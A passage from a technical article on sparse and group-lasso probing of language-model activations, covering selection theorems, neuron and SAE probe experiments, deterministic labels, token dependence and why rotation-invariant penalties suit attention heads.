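For $k = 2$, ranking single activations by their covariance with the label returns a wrong pair, because $x_3$ ranks first at 1.2, compared with 1 for the others. Optimal search returns the right pair, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together explain the full signal variance of 2, whereas either of them with $x_3$ explains only 1.56. The lasso's own selection is wrong for every penalty $\lambda$ in this example. The ℓ1 rule, which keeps only the $k$ largest lasso coefficients, returns the right pair for every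 $\lambda$ below 0.47, but it requires knowing that $k$ should be 2.

For $k = 1$, optimal search returns $x_3$, which alone explains a variance of 1.44, compared with 1 for each of the others. A single-neuron probe finds the best single predictor, which need not be in the population support.

A neuron can also be useful only in combination with another, like head 11 in the French example. Suppose that neuron A outputs the label, coded as +1 for French and −1 for English, plus Gaussian noise $v$ with a standard deviation of 3, and neuron B outputs only $v$. A alone classifies about 63% of texts correctly, while A − B is exactly the label. But B has a mean difference of zero, so a ranking by mean difference puts it last. As $\lambda$ decreases, a lasso probe on standardised activations adds A at $\lambda = 0.32$ and B at $\lambda = 0.15$. It adds B because B correlates with the residual once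 A has a coefficient.

The ℓ1-ℓq penalty does the same for whole groups. The fit solves for all coefficients at once, so it can add a head that is useful only for cancelling noise in another head. Mean difference can be extended to groups by taking the root mean square of the differences over a head's coordinates. If all coordinates were orthonormal, heads would enter a group lasso in the order of this score. Like the version for neurons, the score would miss a head that outputs only $v$.

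The experiments of Gurnee and colleagues could not show how much joint selection gains, because every rule started from neurons that had passed the mean-difference filter. In the smallest model, the filter kept half of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. In the largest, it kept one in sixteen and would probably have removed a neuron like B before the joint rules were applied. Their optimal search was also limited to the 50 neurons it received, so its selections are optimal only among those.

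Some evidence suggests that mean differences carry most of the signal for certain labels. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that detect false answers in three models with about 7 billion parameters. When they removed the direction that separates the two class averages, detection fell to chance. However, a classifier that used every dimension was more accurate than one that used a single direction. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the mean difference for correlations among activations, closed about 73% of that gap. Correlations therefore seem to account for most of the extra accuracy, and ranking coordinates one at a time ignores them.

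### What the neurons in Pythia respond to

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven language models from the openly available Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 features from ten collections, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words, and facts about people, such as occupation.

In early layers, the researchers found many single neurons that each identified one of 21 compound words almost perfectly in the probe data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron's other triggers were different. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition. The weights support this reading. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers have large input weights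 and strongly negative biases, a pattern that also appears in small networks known to use superposition.

Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to a single property of the whole context, such as French text or code in the language Go. One neuron in the billion-parameter model was active on the word "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use it. Setting a French neuron to zero increased the average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Loss on other languages barely changed.

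To study the effect of model size, the researchers used adaptive thresholding to reduce $k$ from 256 to 1. On average, probes on larger models needed fewer neurons to reach the same accuracy, especially for programming languages and facts about people. The number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some very simple features, such as capital letters, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models. A possible reason is that a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for capitals needs all of them.

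Some features had no sparse representation. Probes for whether a factual statement was false kept improving until $k$ was about 1,024, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspected that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

A probe may need several neurons for more than one reason. If one neuron predicts "is an athlete" badly and five predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or each of the five may respond to a different sport. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the neurons are active for the same athletes. This doesn't work for a feature like "living female soccer player", which a model might represent with one neuron for each of the three properties.

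### SAE latents, transcoder features and neurons again

If superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, the latents of a sparse autoencoder might be better inputs for a sparse probe than neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They ranked the latents by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a lasso-penalised logistic regression on those. They compared methods by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

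To imitate a researcher who can choose among methods, they picked the method with the best validation AUC for each task and recorded its AUC on the test set. The choices always included five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly, including ridge-penalised logistic regression and small neural networks. When SAE probes were added to the choices, they had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC was slightly lower than without them. Adding SAE probes did not help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

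An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show that such a result can depend on which tokens each method uses. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. When the baselines could also combine information from several tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

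The single best latent often represented the concept poorly. In distinguishing AI-generated text from human writing, one latent had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a period, and the human texts in a space. The latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the text was translated into French, where it did not activate on the phrase.

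Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) added neurons back to the comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. They tested eight transcoders, for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on the same 113 tasks. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and treated positive and negative activations as separate features. The neurons matched or beat the transcoder features on every model.

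The transcoders did better on the tasks with two-word phrases, so the researchers built a larger test with 1,500 phrases. Neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. The text that most strongly activated the selected neuron or transcoder feature contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can separate a phrase from the negatives in a dataset almost perfectly while responding more strongly to something else, as the early-layer neurons in Pythia did. The researchers conclude that sparse probing can be highly accurate even when the selected feature does not represent the concept.

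Selection is harder still when positive examples are rare, as they would be for a probe meant to detect serious misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Compared with balanced training sets, adding 1,750 negative examples for spam raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045, and adding 340 for honesty raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. Their SAE probes started from the 1,024 latents with the largest difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples.

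Adding negatives makes a latent's mean difference between classes less noisy, but the benefit is limited when there are few positives. If a latent has a standard deviation of one in both classes, its mean difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five positives, this is 0.63 for five negatives and 0.45 for 1,750. If 16,384 irrelevant latents were independent and Gaussian, their largest mean difference would typically be about 2.6 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. A relevant latent with a difference of one standard deviation would rank below some irrelevant ones in both cases. A probe on 1,024 latents can still predict well, since it doesn't depend on how the top latents are ordered.

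### Probes of whole heads and layers

The lasso is still a common way to choose coordinates from an entire network. *H-Neurons* (2025) used it in six language models to find neurons whose activations predict false answers. For one of the models, the probe's accuracy ranged from 68.6% to 95.9% depending on the set of questions. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) combined sparse probing with interventions and measured their effects with a separate, fixed ridge probe.

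*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applied a lasso probe to the hidden states of all layers, then refitted the chosen coordinates with a ridge penalty. The chosen coordinates were spread over many layers, with a high concentration in the last. The lasso has no extra penalty for using a coordinate from a layer that is otherwise unused, so the number of coordinates chosen from each layer should not be read as a selection of layers.

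When the groups are attention heads, researchers have usually tested them one at a time. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a separate linear probe on the output of every head to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached a validation accuracy of 83.3%. Each probe uses all of a head's coordinates together, unlike methods that rank single neurons. But it scores each head separately, so the top ten heads could all carry the same signal, and a head that helps only in combination with another would look useless. The lasso probe in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* weighs heads against each other, but it uses only one number from each.

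Other work on neural networks also uses group penalties. *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) adds a group lasso penalty during training and treats each neuron's outgoing weights as one group, so that training removes whole neurons. *LinEAS* (2025) penalizes both groups and single units as it learns changes to activations that steer the output of Gemma 2 2B towards a concept. With a strong group penalty, it consistently chose the same few layers for different concepts. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes a model related to the SAE, with latents arranged in groups. The released code uses the name "Group Lasso", but the method leaves a group unchanged if the length of its coefficient vector exceeds a learned threshold, so it avoids the shrinkage that causes the lasso's selection errors. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language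 Models* (2026) also looks for a small set of important heads, but it disables heads instead of probing their activations.

No one seems to have published a probe of a language model's activations that uses a group penalty, or tested whether such a probe recovers the correct groups. The closest result is a theorem in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025). The paper uses the group lasso to match human concepts to groups of learned variables, and proves that the estimator identifies the correct group with high probability, given a condition on the design matrix and enough data. The proof assumes that each concept depends on exactly one group. A label that depends on two heads, such as A and B above, would violate this assumption.

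## Labels, linearity and noise in probe data

The selection theorems assume that labels equal a weighted sum of activations plus independent Gaussian noise, but most probe datasets contain little noise. For example, whether a text is in French depends only on the text, and so do the network's activations, so repeating the experiment on the same texts gives the same labels and design matrix. The error left by a linear probe is mostly approximation error, the gap between the label and the best linear function of the activations.

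### A residual that depends on the activations

If no two texts with different labels produce the same activations, the label is an exact function of them, $Y = f(x)$. The residual

$$\varepsilon = f(x) - x^\top\beta^* - b^*$$

is then a function of the activations too. Suppose that $x$ is a single activation with a standard Gaussian distribution, and that the label is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best linear predictor is $0.5 + 0.40x$, which explains 64% of the label's variance. The other 36% might look like noise, but anyone who knows $x$ can compute it. For positive $x$ the residual is $0.5 - 0.40x$, which is above zero up to $x = 1.25$ and below zero after that.

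Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, faced the same problem with CircuitLasso, which uses lasso regressions to predict the activations of later components from those of earlier ones. Because a language model's activations are deterministic, they treat the residual as linearization error, and they say that the assumptions of linearity and independent noise hold only approximately. Probe labels, however, can contain some real noise, such as when annotators disagree or make mistakes.

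Liu and Zhang's theorem on selection treats the activations as fixed and the noise as random. If the label is deterministic, fixing the activations also fixes the residual. The only randomness is then in the choice of texts, so a suitable theory has to treat each text as a random draw. Chatterjee's theorem on prediction treats the activations as random, but it also assumes a true linear model with independent Gaussian noise.

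The residual of the best linear predictor is uncorrelated with every activation but need not be independent of them, which affects how large $\lambda$ must be. Over repeated samples of $n$ texts, the sample covariance between activation $x_j$ and the residual $\varepsilon$ has variance $\mathbb{E}(x_j^2\varepsilon^2)/n$. For an activation with variance one, this equals the usual $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average residual variance, only if $x_j^2$ and $\varepsilon^2$ are uncorrelated. For example, suppose an irrelevant neuron is active on 1% of texts, and the residual is about ±0.5 on those texts and ±0.1 elsewhere. After scaling to variance one, the neuron's value is almost 10 when it is active. Its sample covariance with the residual then has a standard deviation 4.5 times what $\sigma^2$ implies, so a $\lambda$ based on $\sigma^2$ could easily be too small to exclude the neuron.

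### The best linear predictor changes with the dataset

When the label is not linear in the activations, $\beta^*$ depends on the dataset as well as the network. Bach writes it as $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds their covariances with the label. Both depend on which texts the researcher collects.

Suppose activation $x_1$ is 1 on people's names and 0 elsewhere, and activation $x_2$ is 1 on political content and 0 elsewhere. The label is 1 on politicians' names, where both activations are 1. Half the examples in each dataset below are positive, and the datasets differ only in their mix of negatives.

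| Negative examples | $\beta^*_1$ (name) | $\beta^*_2$ (politics) | Population support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half other names, half random tokens | 0 | 1 | {2} |
| Half political words, half random tokens | 1 | 0 | {1} |
| 45% other names, 10% political words, 45% random tokens | 0.29 | 0.79 | {1, 2} |
| One third of each | 0.60 | 0.60 | {1, 2} |

Here "random tokens" are neither names nor political. In the first dataset, $x_2$ alone equals the label, because every political token is a politician's name. In the second, $x_1$ alone equals the label. The linear model fits both datasets perfectly. The correlation condition also holds, because there is one relevant activation and its correlation with the other is only 0.58. With enough data, a lasso probe would therefore select the relevant activation in each dataset, and return disjoint sets for the same network and concept.

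Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for political content in general if the dataset contains only people's names. Using both other names and political words as negatives gives both activations nonzero coefficients, but the coefficients still depend on the proportions of the two kinds of negatives.

A nonlinear label can leave the support unchanged. Suppose the activations are jointly Gaussian and the label depends on them only through one score $x^\top\gamma$, for instance by being 1 when the score is positive. The part of $x$ that is uncorrelated with the score is then independent of it, and so also of the label. Therefore $\beta^*$ is a multiple of $\gamma$, and the two have the same support unless the multiple is zero. The politician label also depends on a single score, $x_1 + x_2$, but this argument doesn't apply to it because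 the activations in that example are far from Gaussian.

Balancing the classes can also change $\beta^*$. If the probability of a positive label is linear in the activations across all texts, it generally stops being linear when a researcher keeps every positive and a tenth of the negatives. The logistic model avoids this problem, but only if the log-odds are linear across all texts. Keeping a tenth of the negatives multiplies the odds of a positive label by ten at every $x$, which adds $\log 10$ to the log-odds and changes only the constant $b$.

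### Logistic loss and what it guarantees

Suppose labels are random given the activations, with probability $\pi$ of being 1. Their variance is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 for an ambiguous text with $\pi = 0.5$ and about 0.01 for one with $\pi = 0.99$. Non-Gaussian noise is a minor problem because the errors are bounded, and Nardi and Rinaldo's version of the selection theorem allows bounded errors. A more serious problem is that a linear function of the activations can easily predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, which is why most probes use the logistic loss.

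Lee, Sun and Taylor (2013), in *On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators*, prove a selection theorem that covers smooth convex losses and group penalties. For a logistic probe, it replaces the covariance matrix in the irrepresentable condition with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the true coefficients,

$$Q = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

Texts that the true model classifies with near certainty therefore have little effect on the condition. An irrelevant head that correlates strongly with the relevant ones only in ambiguous texts, such as those that mix French and English, can make the condition fail even if its overall correlation with them is low.

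The three-activation example from the section on exact selection still fails the condition under this weighting. In that example, $x_3$ equals $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$ plus an independent part. If the log-odds are proportional to $x_1 + x_2$, the weights depend only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the regression coefficients stay at 0.6 and the condition's value is 1.2 for the logistic loss too.

If the condition holds, the theorem gives a range for $\lambda$. The lower limit is a multiple of the dual norm of the loss gradient at the true coefficients. The upper limit depends on how fast the curvature of the loss changes. Squared error has constant curvature, so there is no upper limit in that case. For any $\lambda$ in the range, the solution is unique, contains no irrelevant group, and keeps every relevant group whose coefficient vector has a large enough norm.

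Similar results exist for the lasso. One, in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009), also uses a weighted matrix and assumes the logistic model is correct. That assumption is natural in graphical models where each variable has a logistic distribution given the others. *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection Using $\ell_1$-Regularized Logistic Regression* (2008) shows that the lasso recovers which binary variables interact directly, if each has a bounded number of neighbours and $n/\log p$ is large enough. For variables with more than two values, Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018) use a group constraint in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models* and again recover the whole graph from independent samples. A variable in these models remains random even when all the others are known, whereas a probe label is seldom random given the activations.

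Oracle inequalities, which compare the fit with the best approximation, need weaker assumptions. Blazère, Loubes and Gamboa (2013), in *Oracle inequalities for a Group Lasso procedure applied to generalized linear models*, prove them for a class of models that includes logistic regression. *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso* allows the true log-odds to be any function $f_0$ and gives two bounds. The first requires only independent labels and bounded activations. It shows that the fitted probe's expected logistic loss is at most that of any competing probe plus a term proportional to the sum of the lengths of the competitor's coefficient vectors.

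For 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 10,000 texts, with no activation above five standard deviations, the extra term is about 1.2 times that total length at 90% probability. A probe that gives every text a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative for any competitor with a total length above about 0.6.

The second bound shrinks faster with $n$, but it also requires a restricted eigenvalue condition and a limit on the size of $f_0$. If the text determines the label, the log-odds are plus or minus infinity, which violates that limit. The first bound still holds, but it then only compares the probe's loss with that of other probes on the same texts and labels, and any penalised fit controls this difference by construction.

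Axiotis and Yasuda (2023), in *Performance of $\ell_1$ Regularization for Sparse Convex Optimization*, use no noise model at all, which suits deterministic labels better. They fit a group lasso with $\lambda$ just below the value at which every group drops out, and show that it picks a group with the largest gradient norm. They then remove the penalty from that group and repeat. After $k$ rounds, refitting the chosen groups without a penalty lowers the loss by at least a fraction

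$$1 - e^{-\mu/L}$$

of what the best $k$ groups could achieve. Here $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss over sets of $2k$ groups, and $L$ is an upper limit on it within single groups.

The guarantee covers how much the procedure reduces the loss, not whether it selects the correct groups. In the three-activation example, the procedure selects $x_3$ first and then $x_1$ or $x_2$, so it never finds the correct pair in two rounds. The pair it selects still achieves 78% of the best possible reduction in squared error, above the guaranteed 14%.

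### When a linear score separates the labels

In every dataset of the politician example, the score $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ is positive for all politicians and negative for everything else, so unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution (see the section on the penalty). Collecting more data does not help, because no best logistic predictor exists even for the whole distribution. $\beta^*$ and the population support are therefore undefined.

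With a penalty, the size of the coefficients depends on $\lambda$. In the simplest case, one activation is +1 for all positives and −1 for all negatives, with equally many of each. The lasso then minimises $\log(1 + e^{-\beta}) + \lambda|\beta|$, and for $\lambda < 0.5$ the solution is

$$\hat\beta = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The coefficient is 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 4.6 for 0.01 and 6.9 for 0.001, although the labels are the same in all three cases. It increases without limit as $\lambda$ falls.

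The penalty can also determine which groups the probe uses. An example's margin is its score if the label is positive, and minus its score if the label is negative. When $\lambda$ is small, the coefficients are large, and an example with margin $m$ adds about $e^{-m}$ to the loss. The examples with the smallest margins therefore account for most of the loss, so the best direction for the coefficients is the one with the largest minimum margin per unit of penalty.

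Suppose two heads, each with two coordinates, both separate French from English. In head A, one coordinate always has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 0.5, while the other is unrelated noise. In head B, both coordinates have the correct sign and absolute values of at least 0.4. Apart from these constraints, the informative coordinates vary independently.

| Penalty | Minimum margin per unit of penalty, head A | Head B |
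|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Group lasso | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In a large sample with a small $\lambda$, the lasso therefore puts nearly all its weight on head A, and the group lasso puts nearly all its weight on head B. Both heads classify every text correctly, so the labels cannot be used to choose between them.

Separable data also weaken the optimisation guarantees. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (2023) points out that the logistic loss is not strongly convex, so results that need a bounded ratio between its largest and smallest curvature do not apply directly. In Axiotis and Yasuda's guarantee, $\mu$ approaches zero as the coefficients grow, and so the guaranteed fraction does too. A small ridge penalty keeps $\mu$ positive, but the selected groups may then also depend on the penalty's strength.

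### Tokens from the same document

Many probes use one row per token, and tokens from the same document share its topic, author and style. Suppose that there are $D$ documents of $M$ tokens each, and that some quantity has variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two tokens of the same document. If documents are independent, the average over all $n = DM$ tokens has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (M-1)\rho\big).$$

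For 200 documents of 50 tokens and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor in brackets is 15.7, so the 10,000 rows give an average about as precise as 637 independent rows would. Adding documents improves precision far more than adding tokens to each document.

| Documents | Tokens per document | Rows | Effective sample size for a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 637 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 651 |
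| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 1,274 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With 200 documents, the effective size can never exceed $200/0.3 \approx 667$, however long they are.

The penalty has to exceed the noise in the average product of activation and residual, $\frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}\varepsilon_i$, so the relevant $\rho$ is the within-document correlation of these products. If activation and residual are independent and each has a within-document correlation of 0.3, the products have a correlation of 0.09, and the effective size is about 1,850. If the label applies to the whole document, as a language label does, the residual may be almost constant within the document, and the products then have nearly the same correlation as the activation.

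At $\rho = 0.3$ for the products, $\lambda$ has to be about four times higher than for independent rows, since $\sqrt{15.7} \approx 4$. The weakest relevant head needs coefficients about four times larger to stay in the probe, so it must explain about 16 times as much variance. Error rates proportional to $1/n$ increase by a factor of 15.7. For three relevant heads out of 32, Huang and Zhang's rate rises from 0.04 with 10,000 independent texts to about 0.6.

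Cross-validation must keep all tokens of a document in the same part. If a researcher instead assigns tokens at random to five parts, a held-out token has about 40 tokens from its own document in the training data. If the residuals have a within-document correlation of 0.3, the average residual of those 40 tokens explains 28% of the variance in the held-out token's residual. A probe with enough coordinates to distinguish individual documents could use this correlation, and would then seem more accurate than it is on new documents. The researcher would tend to choose too small a $\lambda$ and keep too many groups.

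Gurnee and colleagues averaged each text's activations when probing for language. This leaves one row per text, which avoids dependence between rows from the same text, but texts built from the same template can still be dependent.

The closest theory for dependent rows concerns time series. Wong, Li and Tewari (2017), in *Lasso Guarantees for $\beta$-Mixing Heavy Tailed Time Series*, bound the lasso's estimation and prediction errors relative to the best linear predictor, without assuming that the true relationship is linear. They require the process to have the same distribution at every time and its dependence to fade with distance. For Gaussian data, their $\lambda$ is proportional to

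$$S\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}},$$

where $S$ is a sum of dependence coefficients over all distances. If the sum stays finite as the series grows, the usual rate holds with a larger constant.

A long sequence of independent documents roughly fits this description, since dependence ends at each document's boundary. The bound is pessimistic because $\lambda$ grows with the whole sum, while the noise grows only with the square root of the sum of correlations within a document (the factor 15.7 above). A second result by Wong and colleagues allows data with heavier tails and dependence that fades quickly. Its rate has no factor $S$, and dependence instead affects the constants, the minimum sample size and the probability that the bound holds.

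Neither result covers groups or exact selection. The theorem by Lee and colleagues could cover both, because it is a deterministic statement about a given dataset. Dependence affects it only through the size of the gradient and the properties of $Q$. If the documents are independent, a researcher could bound the gradient, which is an average over documents, by treating each document as one observation.

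### What Bach's assumptions rescue

If the strict correlation condition holds, a group lasso probe with squared error can find the population support despite approximation error, by Bach's theorem. But the theorem has other requirements that probe data can violate.

Bach assumes independent sampling and leaves dependent data to future work. The proof that the strict condition is sufficient uses independence only to show that sample covariances approach their true values at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If documents are independent and of bounded length, the covariances still converge at this rate as the number of documents grows, so the proof holds when $n$ counts documents.

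The covariance matrix of all the activations must also be invertible, which some natural choices of inputs prevent. A head's contribution to the residual stream, $W_O r_i$, can have thousands of entries, but they are all linear combinations of the 128 entries of $r_i$. If a probe's inputs include the stream before and after a layer, along with the layer's output, their columns are exactly linearly dependent. An SAE latent that is never active in the dataset has zero variance. Using $r_i$ itself and dropping constant columns removes some of these problems, although the remaining columns can still be nearly dependent.

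Finally, Bach assumes that the expected squared residual, given the activations, stays above some positive constant. A deterministic label violates this wherever the linear predictor equals the label, as at $x = \pm1.25$ in the threshold example. But Bach uses this assumption only to prove that the weak condition is necessary, so a deterministic label does not invalidate the sufficiency result.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of groups, which is reasonable for 32 heads and 100,000 documents but not for half a million neurons and 2,000 texts.

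### Logits have known coefficients

A regression can satisfy both linearity and the noise assumption exactly if its target is the network's own output. Just before predicting the next token, a transformer normalises the final residual stream and takes its inner product with a vector for each possible token. The resulting scores are called logits. The final normalisation divides the stream, itself a sum of layer outputs, by a scale $\tau$ that depends on the input. If we hold $\tau$ at its recorded value for each input, the logit of token $t$ is, up to a constant,

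$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,w_t^\top\Big(e + \sum_j W_{O,j}\,r_j + \sum_l m_l\Big),$$

where $r_j$ is the output of head $j$ at the last token, $m_l$ is the output of MLP layer $l$, and $e$ collects the token's starting vector and any bias terms. The vector $w_t$ includes the fixed weights of the normalisation and any subtraction of the mean.

The logit is therefore an exact sum of component contributions. If each contribution enters a regression as a single number, every coefficient is one. If the activations $r_j/\tau$ enter as a group instead, the group's coefficients are $W_{O,j}^\top w_t$, which can be computed from the network's weights. The regression has no noise or approximation error, and when the covariance matrix of the inputs is invertible, $\beta^*$ is the same for every dataset. The activations have to be divided by $\tau$ first, because otherwise the coefficients would change between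 inputs.

These coefficients measure only direct contributions. If a head affects the logit by changing what a later layer does, the effect appears in that layer's contribution.

The decomposition also requires every component to be in the regression. Suppose that a researcher includes one head with contribution $c_1$ and leaves out an MLP layer with contribution $c_2$. The head's coefficient in the best linear predictor is then

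$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_1, c_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(c_1)}.$$

The coefficient falls to 0.5 if the layer cancels half of what the head writes ($c_2 = -c_1/2$ plus an unrelated term), and to zero if it cancels everything, which removes the head from the population support. When all components are included, almost all of them have nonzero coefficients, so this regression satisfies the linear model exactly but has no sparse set of groups to recover.

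## Whether a sparse set of groups exists, and how groups are chosen

Whether a label has a sparse support depends on the coordinates as well as on the network. Suppose that a label equals the output of one neuron, $y = x_1$, and that a second neuron, $x_2$, is irrelevant. A probe needs a single coefficient, $\beta = (1, 0)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2},$$

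and $y = 0.71\,z_1 + 0.71\,z_2$. The predictions are identical for every input, but the probe now has two nonzero coefficients. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would turn one coefficient of 1 into 4,096 coefficients with a typical size of 0.016. A claim that few groups matter is therefore informative only if something about the network fixes the axes, or at least the boundaries between groups.

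### Which axes the architecture fixes

As the first section noted, rotating the residual stream changes nothing if every matrix rotates to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for an MLP layer $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $x$ is the stream and $\sigma$ applies the nonlinear function to every entry. For any rotation $Q$, replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The layer's output is then

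$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = QF(x).$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear function and reappears after it. Attention layers also read and write the stream through matrices, so the same argument applies to them. *ARO* (2026) points out that RMSNorm, a common normalisation step that divides the stream by its root mean square, commutes with rotations. The embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one $Q$.

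Neurons cannot be rotated freely in this way, because that would require $\sigma(Qh) = Q\sigma(h)$, which fails for the 45-degree rotation above. If $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero and $h = (1, -1)$, the left side is $(1.41, 0)$ and the right side is $(0.71, 0.71)$.

An attention head is an intermediate case, because the architecture fixes which coordinates belong to each head but not the axes inside it. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that replacing $W_V$ with $S^{-1}W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OS$ leaves the head's contribution to the stream unchanged for any invertible matrix $S$. The head's output $r$ becomes $S^{-1}r$, so even the relative scales of its 128 coordinates are arbitrary. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), each head has its own such matrix, and the heads can only swap places with one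 another.

### The axes of trained residual streams

Training may still make some axes special even when the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features had random directions, the entries of an activation vector would look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the activations reduced it to almost exactly 3. A typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates.

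The researchers suspected that the preferred axes came from Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. Later work supports this. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a model with 12 million parameters that had no preferred axes when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. In a small matrix problem in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the starting point changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same solution up to rounding error.

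The preference for the original axes seems too weak to make single stream coordinates good units for selection. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. They also fitted ridge probes for grammatical and word-meaning labels. In every model, the coefficients had higher kurtosis on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones, so a few coefficients were much larger than the rest, but the rest need not be close to zero. A rotation chosen to align the axes with the labels did far better than the original axes.

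*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that the stream axes of separately trained copies of Pythia-70m differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. The two findings are compatible, since a test of the overall rotation could easily miss a difference of 0.02 in correlation.

### Why q = 2 suits heads and subspaces

For any rotation $Q$ of the coordinates in group $j$, the group's predictions are $X_j\beta_j = (X_jQ^\top)(Q\beta_j)$, so the rotated columns need the coefficients $Q\beta_j$. Their squared length is

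$$\|Q\beta_j\|_2^2 = \beta_j^\top Q^\top Q\beta_j = \|\beta_j\|_2^2 .$$

With $q = 2$, neither the prediction error nor the penalty changes, so the fitted coefficients rotate with the axes and the probe selects the same groups.

Group B from the section on the penalty shows that $q = 1$ and $q = \infty$ lack this property. Its two orthonormal coordinates have correlations of 0.5 and 0 with the label, and a 45-degree rotation changes both correlations to 0.354.

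| | $q = 1$ | $q = 2$ | $q = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the coefficients (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm after the rotation | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| B enters at $\lambda =$ | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| B enters after the rotation at $\lambda =$ | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |

The competing group A enters at 0.30, so under $q = \infty$ the rotation changes which group enters first. The Euclidean norm ($q = 2$) and its multiples are the only norms unaffected by rotation, because a rotation can carry any vector to any other vector of the same length.

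For a head or a subspace, then, only $q = 2$ keeps the selection from depending on arbitrary axes. In a group of neurons, however, it makes sense to ask which neurons matter. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) adds a lasso term to the group penalty, so that some coefficients in a selected group can still be zero. In an attention head, the extra term would make the selection depend on the axes again.

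### Scaling whole groups instead of single columns

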